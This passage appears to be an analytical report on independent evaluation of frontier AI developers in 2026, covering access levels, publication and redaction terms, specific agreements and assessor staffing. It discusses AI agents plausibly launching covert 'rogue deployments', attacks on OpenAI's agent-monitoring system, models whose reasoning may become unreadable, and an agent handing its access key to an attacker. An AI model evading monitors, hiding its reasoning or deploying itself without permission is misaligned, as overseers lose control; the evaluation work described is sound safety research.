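Some evaluations since January 2026 have gone beyond level 1 in certain respects. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is closer to level 2 in its duration and access to inside information, but it covered a narrow question at one company. Level 2 also requires accredited auditors, and nobody accredits them yet, so no audit could strictly have reached it.

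Level 2 would probably be enough for a buyer who trusts the developer to be honest but worries about mistakes, but it would not satisfy a government that suspects a company of hiding a training run. Brundage and colleagues designed level 4 for that kind of distrust, including distrust between countries. They suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an AI safety agreement.

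### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows what an evaluator could obtain from several leading developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered the AI agents they used internally from 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report. METR examined the companies rather than a particular product, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly rather than tied to releases.

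METR wanted to know whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Agents might do this on the company's own computers, without copying a model's weights to an outside machine. METR grouped the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts would succeed despite the safeguards).

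METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against the company's efforts to find and stop it. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

An evaluator with only a customer's account could not have reached this conclusion, because it would not have seen the internal models or known how the companies monitored them. The July attack on Hugging Face supports METR's decision to examine internal use before a model is released. It does not directly confirm METR's finding, because OpenAI had started the agents itself for a test.

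METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the exercise as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. The terms were still generous to the companies. None of them could veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But a company could leave the exercise without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report whether another company took part and withdrew. If companies that expect poor results are more likely to leave, the published results will be too favourable.

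Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information. METR says they cut some interesting supporting details but, except where the report notes it, nothing important to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore useful evidence about the leading developers as a group, but it would not help an insurer decide which of them to cover.

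Access has improved considerably since ARC's test of GPT-4. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received early versions of the model and the final launch candidates. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report when it reviewed the company's claims about Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares the *Frontier Risk Report* with some earlier and later evaluations.

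| Evaluation | What the evaluators received | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Several early versions | No fine-tuning and no final version |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Early versions, some with fewer safeguards; raw reasoning for several groups | OpenAI had to approve publications |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Unredacted risk report and other internal material | One model and one kind of risk |
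| *Frontier Risk Report*, February to March 2026 | Best internal models, raw reasoning and company information from four developers | Companies could leave silently and withhold details |
| Hugging Face investigation, July to August 2026 | Six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts | Seven agreed questions; no ability to query the main model involved |
| Anthropic research-speed review, autumn 2026 | About eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the public version |

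Investigators can have deep access to one kind of evidence and still lack another. In the Hugging Face investigation, they had unusually full transcripts but could not rerun the model to test an explanation or directly examine data from the infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

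### Why developers limit access

Developers' main worry is leaks. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, with protection for training data and model weights, and to show first that they can handle sensitive material. This concern has some basis. An outsider can use log-probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture, and someone who stole access to a helpful-only version could use it to plan an attack. Evaluators who work with several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

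To repeat a developer's tests, an outsider needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the Forum says this is often difficult to arrange. The developer's engineers and lawyers have to support the evaluator when they may already be busy with a release, and a long evaluation can delay that release. If the developer keeps improving the model during the evaluation, the evaluator may end up testing a version that differs too much from the final one.

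The Forum is also less convinced than many evaluators that deeper access is worth the trouble. It points out that few organisations can do rigorous work, that their methods vary in quality, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. For outsiders applying their own methods, it thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough. It says only that a version with limited safety training may "potentially be helpful". This understates the need in dangerous-capability evaluations, because an evaluator without such a version often cannot tell whether the model was unable to help or refused.

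OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out a more flexible policy. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models it intends to release, but it provides helpful-only models or non-public information when it considers them necessary for an evaluation. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested GPT-5 with and without safeguards, and several other groups could read its raw reasoning.

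OpenAI sometimes prefers to have outsiders review its methods. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organisations outside the largest developers could repeat that work, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks. It changed the final process on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

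This was a sensible use of scarce expertise, and a small evaluator would have learned little from a crude imitation of the experiment. But reviewers who only read about an experiment may miss mistakes in how it was run. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this weakness in reviews of methodology. A certifier would need to repeat at least a sample of the tests, preferably on the developer's computers.

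### How developers could provide more

Working on the developer's premises can give evaluators deeper access with less risk of a leak. Remote evaluators often need login details that work over the internet, which a thief could use from anywhere. On site, the developer can supply the computers, record what evaluators open and check any notes they take out of the building. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank has to provide a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. Lawyers in patent cases likewise examine an opponent's source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away.

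Evaluators would still remember what they had seen. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, similar to the one-year restriction on certain senior American bank examiners. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some ways be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

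Developers can also provide access in stages. An evaluator might begin with Access Level 1 and receive fine-tuning access or internal records after showing that it can protect them, or after a test result raises a concern. Its accounts could expire automatically. New technology may eventually let evaluators examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and AISI using secure hardware, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small systems not in commercial use.

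A liaison at the company can reduce the burden by arranging interviews, finding documents and solving technical problems, so the evaluator does not have to approach each team separately. Standard contracts would also save time. Much of the remaining work is like onboarding a new employee, which developers do constantly. The burden may be harder on evaluators, because a small organisation that sends several people to one developer has fewer people left to test other models.

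These measures address the concern about leaks better than the concern about delay, because a secure room doesn't give evaluators more time. The most practical way to avoid holding up a release is to start earlier, with evaluators who already know the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly for this reason, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to forms of embedded evaluation.

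Evaluators and developers also need a rule for settling disagreements about what is necessary. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, the company being evaluated had the final say. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give evaluators any additional information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the evaluator. This is a better default because a certifier could then report what it requested and why the developer refused.

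### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to an official standard for access. The Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it still have to show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information or access to models.

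The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time for external evaluators. It is most specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, it also requires developers to give external evaluators the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are likely to be similar.

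Beyond that, developers and evaluators have to interpret "appropriate" for themselves. Under the Code, it can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three Access Levels, but acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree. They also warn that following best practice or the state of the art is not always enough to comply.

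On their reading, the Code does not specify when an evaluator needs fine-tuning or white-box access. The standard can also become partly circular, because best practice depends on what developers already accept as good practice. If no developer lets outsiders examine a closed model's internals, each can argue that best practice does not require it. The Commission could fix this by stating what access it expects for each kind of claim. An evaluator could then ask to fine-tune a model without first proving that other developers allow it.

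## Agreeing on secrecy and the right to publish

Evaluators with deep access learn things that developers have reasons to keep secret. They need some of this information to judge a model, and the public needs to know what they found. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that they clash because information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The contract between them may then determine whether the public hears about a problem.

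### Which secrets justify silence

Trade secrets, such as a model's architecture, training methods and computing power, justify leaving technical details out of a report, but they seldom justify leaving out the conclusion. An evaluator can report that a change in training made a model more deceptive without explaining how the change worked.

Customers' personal data deserves stronger protection, and evaluators rarely need to publish any of it. They can report how many users asked for help with a weapon without identifying anyone. Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, is a harder problem. If a company's lawyers lead an incident investigation, the company may claim their findings are privileged. An evaluator should get written agreement beforehand that it can see the original logs and transcripts, even if it cannot see the lawyers' analysis.

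Secrecy is most justified for dangerous knowledge. An evaluator that got a model to write working instructions for a deadlier virus should never publish them, though it should report that the model could write them. Flaws in safeguards usually need to stay secret only for a time, because publishing them is much safer once the developer has fixed them. After METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI has since told the evaluators that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published.

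Evaluators have secrets too, mainly their test questions. If the questions appear online, they can end up in the training data of later models, which might then reproduce memorized answers. An evaluator can reasonably withhold most of its questions if it publishes its methods and some examples, and lets another evaluator inspect the rest.

### Three agreements compared

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly to measure how well it performs software tasks. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun working inside the company. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's terms differ by assessor, and the table uses Apollo's.

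| Clause | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model before release | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Access | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
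| Off limits | Anything OpenAI did not provide | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to employees | Not among the access METR listed | Allowed, apart from the excluded subjects | Approved employees; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others |
| Approval to publish | Required | Not required | No general veto, but a special rule for what employees say |
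| Redactions | Covered by OpenAI's right of approval | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | No stated right | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

### OpenAI's right to block the GPT-5.6 Sol report

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public post. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. It was free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had become public.

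METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

A developer's right to block publication makes a favourable report less informative, even if the developer never uses that right. Suppose evaluators examined ten models under such terms and found serious problems in two. If the developers blocked those two reports, the public would see eight reports, all of them reassuring. A reader could not tell whether evaluators had found problems in two other models or had examined only eight and found nothing wrong.

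METR defends the arrangement as a way to try out the methods and content of outside evaluations without the friction of formal oversight. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it would not justify issuing certificates on the same terms, because the developer could stop the evaluator from making a refusal public.

METR and Redwood's monitoring exercise in July and August had stricter terms in one respect. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The two organizations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

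### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic had also sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had become more open. On 14 October, METR published a proposal for such agreements, in which it asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

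Six METR staff now have office space and computers at Anthropic. Except on the three excluded subjects, employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). With this default, METR doesn't have to negotiate over each document, and employees know what they may discuss, which protects them if a manager later objects.

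Excluding architecture could cause trouble because developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. METR might discover this by testing the model, but it would be safer if Anthropic had to disclose any architectural change that weakens monitoring.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

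When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report in March, it compared the full text with the public version. It judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. It also tried to indicate where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. Readers can then at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

Redactions can still make a report very hard to check, as they did with METR's November review of Anthropic's research speed. A right to comment on redactions doesn't let readers see the evidence that was removed. A second evaluator with access to the same material could check METR's reasoning without making the secrets public.

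### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may publicly dispute. The third and highest tier has similar publication rights and also gives evaluators access similar to an employee's. METR is in this tier and, in October, was the only evaluator in it.

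SecureBio is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after SecureBio's review of the August report.

It is reasonable for evaluators to prove themselves before they see the most sensitive secrets, but those with the least access generally have less to leak, so it makes less sense to give them the weakest publication rights. SecureBio is a partial exception because it works with dangerous biological knowledge, but a right to redact that knowledge would be enough to protect it. Until the terms change, a favourable first-tier report has the same weakness as the Sol evaluation, so readers need to know the tier of any "independent evaluator" that has reviewed Anthropic's models.

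### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

OpenAI has announced that assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". According to ITPro, these include source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor has its own agreed scope. OpenAI has also published protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

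Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions. Each will describe its methods and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because it dislikes a finding.

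Apollo also can't publish a claim based only on a conversation with an OpenAI employee. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo has to establish this independently, perhaps from logs, or get OpenAI to confirm it formally in an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because engineers can be mistaken about systems they don't run, and readers can hold a company to a formal statement more easily than to an informal remark. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard and may be able to guess who said it. Employees who expect this may say less. If the logs are also unavailable, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

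The other three agreements are narrower or less detailed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because internal models can cause harm before the public knows they exist.

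METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. The second METR assessment, on monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

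Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, also plans to publish findings as it goes. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, because the announcement promises "deep access" without defining it.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its September pledge

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Many safety researchers think OpenAI's November programme falls well short of that pledge, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

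Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the Slack messages of OpenAI's staff, which could show them what employees worry about and whom to interview. Von Arx said that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as a first step and approved of the assessors, but he too concluded that it did not meet the pledge. He pointed out that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House accord it had signed in September and did not mention Altman's promise.

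Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The critics have the better argument. An employee working on safety would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague about a technical problem. The lack of an industry standard might explain why OpenAI wanted to begin cautiously, but Anthropic had given METR much broader terms a month earlier. OpenAI presents the November agreements as only a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge in a later one. For now, its assessors do not have employee-like access.

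The assessors' work can still be useful despite these limits. Apollo, for example, may not need to read everyone's messages to discover that a training method rewarded deception. But the limits make assessors more likely to miss problems that neither they nor OpenAI thought to include in the agreed scope.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company and the researchers disagree about why it fired them.

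OpenAI says an investigation confirmed that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. In its first statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said they had broken "the trust essential to our work". OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The company did not give more specific reasons, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

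Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

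Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that remaining employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

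OpenAI has published no evidence that would let an outsider check its account. The researchers' posts do not prove what the company's investigation found, either. They may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more harshly because they had been outspoken.

Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or reduce its work with METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR in November. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers and talk openly with them. All three still criticised the November terms. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that fell far short of what Altman had promised.

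Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, evaluators still have a practical problem. Employees who help outsiders need to know exactly what they may share, and three of OpenAI's most experienced people in this work lost their jobs in a dispute over that question. Those who remain will probably be more cautious. Before starting work, an evaluator should insist on written rules about what employees may share, and on a named person at the company who can quickly settle doubtful cases.

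### How evaluators protect what they learn

Developers have more reason to fear leaks if the evaluator is careless. METR (2026) has published its confidentiality rules, which sort information into six levels by sensitivity. The most restricted level includes the existence of an unreleased model and the name of the company that made it. METR gives each of these models an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating it see its output.

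Some of the rules deal with leaks that an inexperienced organisation might overlook. Staff should keep codenames and company names out of calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms. They should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because anyone who heard enough such denials could work out which models it can access. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

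METR also restricts what staff can say about developers. Staff have to base any comment on public information and should avoid sweeping claims such as "no lab can do this". They may still make specific criticisms, such as that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. These rules keep staff from hinting at secrets. They also prevent some of the best-informed people outside the companies from speaking freely when a developer makes a misleading claim, which makes the right to publish official reports more important.

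In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. The first began in March, when a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud computer. An application built largely by AI had a flaw that silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its access key and got it.

Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR (2026) explains that the organization was accustomed to heavy traffic and odd error messages during large evaluations, and that the key had no spending limit. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive information, so METR's practice of restricting such access limited the damage.

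In May, attackers began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing login details, possibly to gain access to the most advanced AI models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying its database of test results. A flaw in the tool could have given an outsider unpublished data, including some sensitive model output that METR had stored there by mistake. METR took the tool offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw, which an independent security researcher eventually reported.

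METR and its security consultants believe the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident. The attackers had interacted with the exposed tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems, and added alerts for unusual use of keys.

The disclosure is unusually detailed, and METR deserves credit for describing its own mistakes. The disclosure also strengthens the case for working on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did in the summer monitoring exercise, on computers OpenAI supplied that never left the building.

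Outside certification gives only limited reassurance. METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security credential. A Type I report covers whether an organisation's controls were suitably designed at a given date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A developer could reasonably ask for a Type II report before sharing model weights or training details.

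### What to look for in a published evaluation

A reader who wants to know how far to trust an evaluation should look for its terms before its findings. If the report does not state them, the reader should assume that the developer could have blocked it. These clauses matter most:

- The developer cannot block a conclusion about risk, even one based on confidential evidence. An informal promise to check only for secrets is not enough.
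- The contract lists the categories of information that the developer can remove. The evaluator marks each redaction and can say whether it was justified and whether it weakens a conclusion.
- The developer has a fixed number of days to review the text. Otherwise it can delay an unfavourable report until a newer model has replaced the one tested.
- The evaluator can interview employees in private, and the developer has told them in writing what they may share. If the developer has to confirm what they say, the report lists each refusal.
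- The report states what the evaluator requested and did not receive, with the developer's reason.
- Either side can end the work early, but the evaluator can announce that it has ended. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could withdraw without the public finding out.
- The evaluator has to tell the developer promptly about any breach of its own security, and publish an account once it is safe to do so.

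## Finding and training qualified assessors

The right to read a developer's transcripts and question its engineers is useful only if an evaluator's staff can interpret what they find. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding system of outside audits, and that even advocates of such a system worry about the shortage.

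### The skills one assessment needs

Testing AI models for hacking and biological weapons capabilities requires engineers, security specialists, laboratory biologists and people skilled at drawing out what a model can do. An assessment also needs a statistician to decide how many runs are needed to support the conclusion, and someone to record each decision so that another team can check it.

Several of these skills take years to acquire. METR (2026) has advertised for a cloud engineer with at least eight years' experience to run systems that handle many thousands of isolated programs at once. Working inside AI companies has created a need for further skills. Another METR job posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, ties the role to METR's practice of placing researchers at these companies, where they investigate incidents and test monitoring systems.

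METR's *Senior Software Engineer* posting lists skills from building quick prototypes to explaining technical trade-offs, and adds that "no single person will have them all."

Some of the habits an assessor needs conflict. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* asks for "speed and scrappiness", including the ability to find the small part of a job that produces most of the value. This suits a researcher who has ten days before a release. An auditor also has to do the rest of the job, including the tedious checks, because other people will rely on the result without repeating it. The posting requires close attention to detail, but lists research judgement, project management and strong writing only as desirable. If METR required them all, it would probably have very few candidates.

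Auditing a whole company requires still more skills. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues recommend that auditors examine incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An assessor would need to notice, for example, if managers reward staff for meeting release dates but not for reporting problems. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of these skills, said that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related ones about internal governance.

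Evaluators have to hire teams of specialists who can check each other's work. A biologist may not realise that a model failed because a software tool crashed, and an engineer may miss the flaws in a well-written laboratory plan that would never work.

### The supply of assessors in 2026

The best-known evidence of a shortage is Business Insider's report on its visit to METR's Berkeley office on the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary, reports that METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money, but there were not enough suitable people.

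The headline salary of $503,000 is the top of a range that starts at $286,000 in the evaluation posting, so it does not show that METR offered half a million dollars to everyone it wanted and was turned down. METR's *Careers* page describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to offer. Its president, Chris Painter, made the same comparison to Business Insider. Shares may matter more than salary to someone deciding whether to leave a company like Anthropic, which recently went public.

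METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC (2026). In November, METR's staff page listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams. If the six people METR has placed at Anthropic are all technical staff, they account for almost a quarter of its technical team.

Other organisations have grown faster. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, CNBC reports. But it builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, so its staff may not be ready to test for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks. AVERI was raising money to cover 14 staff when it launched, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, but none of them test models.

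Government institutes such as AISI employ their own testers, but governments also draw on the same small group of outside experts. The European AI Office, which oversees the most advanced models under the EU's AI Act, pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

CNBC reports that the leading developers employ thousands of people. A company of 3,000 that assigned 2% of its staff to dangerous-capability testing would have 60 people doing it, more than METR employs for all its work.

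### A rough estimate of demand

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September. If each of the six companies had one outside team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 36 assessors. If each had separate teams of six for cyberattack, biology and loss of control, they would need 108. At METR's ratio of operations to technical staff, 108 assessors would also need about 30 operations staff.

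These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The accord sets no team size, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, might need less attention than OpenAI. The estimate also leaves out every developer that did not sign, including the Chinese companies behind some of the best open-weight models.

Frequent releases could raise the total. Irwin reports that a bill under negotiation in the Massachusetts legislature would require an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months and an annual compliance audit. If each evaluation takes a team eight weeks, a team that works 44 weeks a year could do five and a half. The eight weeks would include four for testing, which is the 20 business days that the EU's Code treats as appropriate, and four for preparation and writing. The table gives the total number of assessors that all six companies would need across the three specialties.

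| Evaluations at each company | Separate teams for each company | Teams shared between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Every four months | 108 | 72 |
| Every two months | 216 | 126 |

Sharing teams reduces the number of assessors needed only if the companies release their models at different times. If all six released a model in the same month, each would need its own team. Developers might also object to assessors who had just worked with a competitor's secrets.

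Even the lowest estimate, 72 people, is almost three times METR's technical staff. But 216 people is far fewer than the thousands who work for AI developers, many of whom already have some of the skills. Enough capable people exist, so evaluators mainly need to persuade more of them to do this work and then train them.

### Whether people or access is the bottleneck

In 2024, a METR staff member said that developers' reluctance to share access and information limited METR's work more than its own capacity did. The argument was strongest for work that needed little of METR's time, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or having one employee observe a developer's testing. But the staff member conceded that METR could not promise thorough evaluations for all the leading developers at short notice. METR was already advertising for engineers and scientists to build tests of automated AI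 research, so it lacked staff as well as access.

Developers have since given METR much more access, and Barnes now says talent is the main constraint. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that the talent shortage limited how many questions METR could study, particularly questions about how models reason internally. According to 金融界, he would be happy to see the field grow tenfold.

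METR acknowledges in its evaluation posting that its evaluations are "not yet consistently run with the scale, reliability, and speed" that a formal role in regulation would require. Better access alone would not fix these shortcomings.

METR's *Progress Report March–June 2026* also suggests that METR can hire, describing "strong interest from candidates" and new researchers from top doctoral programmes. Painter thinks clear regulation or industry norms would let the field expand very quickly, partly because more AI company employees might then be willing to join METR. Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill, which may make them more willing to complain about a lack of talent than about developers. Barnes may well be right about METR, but evaluators with worse access describe a different problem.

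SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but received only four, and had to reduce the scope of its work. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test before release. According to Axios, several testers often have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

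Extra staff can't make up for limits on time and model access. A job that takes six people 20 business days is 120 person-days of work, so an evaluator would need 30 people to finish it in four days. Those 30 people still could not exceed a cap on requests, or analyse results before the model had produced them.

Access to models, especially enough time with them, therefore limits many pre-release tests more than staffing does. Staffing is more likely to be the main limit on METR's work inside Anthropic. Each shortage also makes the other worse. An evaluator that doesn't know when it will receive the next model can't easily hire for it, and a developer has less reason to open its systems to an organisation that may have nobody free to examine them. A fixed schedule of evaluations would help with both problems.

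Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs has criticised METR's team at Anthropic as too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in comments published by the trade magazine Global Security Mag. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports while it also designs its own tests. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

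John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same magazine, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. He was praising the access and did not address Krell's point about numbers.

Krell is right if "audit" means an examination of the whole company. Six people can still investigate narrower questions, as a single METR researcher did with Anthropic's monitoring. But if a small team finds nothing wrong, readers learn little about the areas it didn't examine, so the team should publish a list of those areas. Krell also wants the number of assessors at Anthropic to grow as its models become more capable, which would be a good test of whether the company sees the arrangement as more than a pilot.

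### Training programmes and secondments

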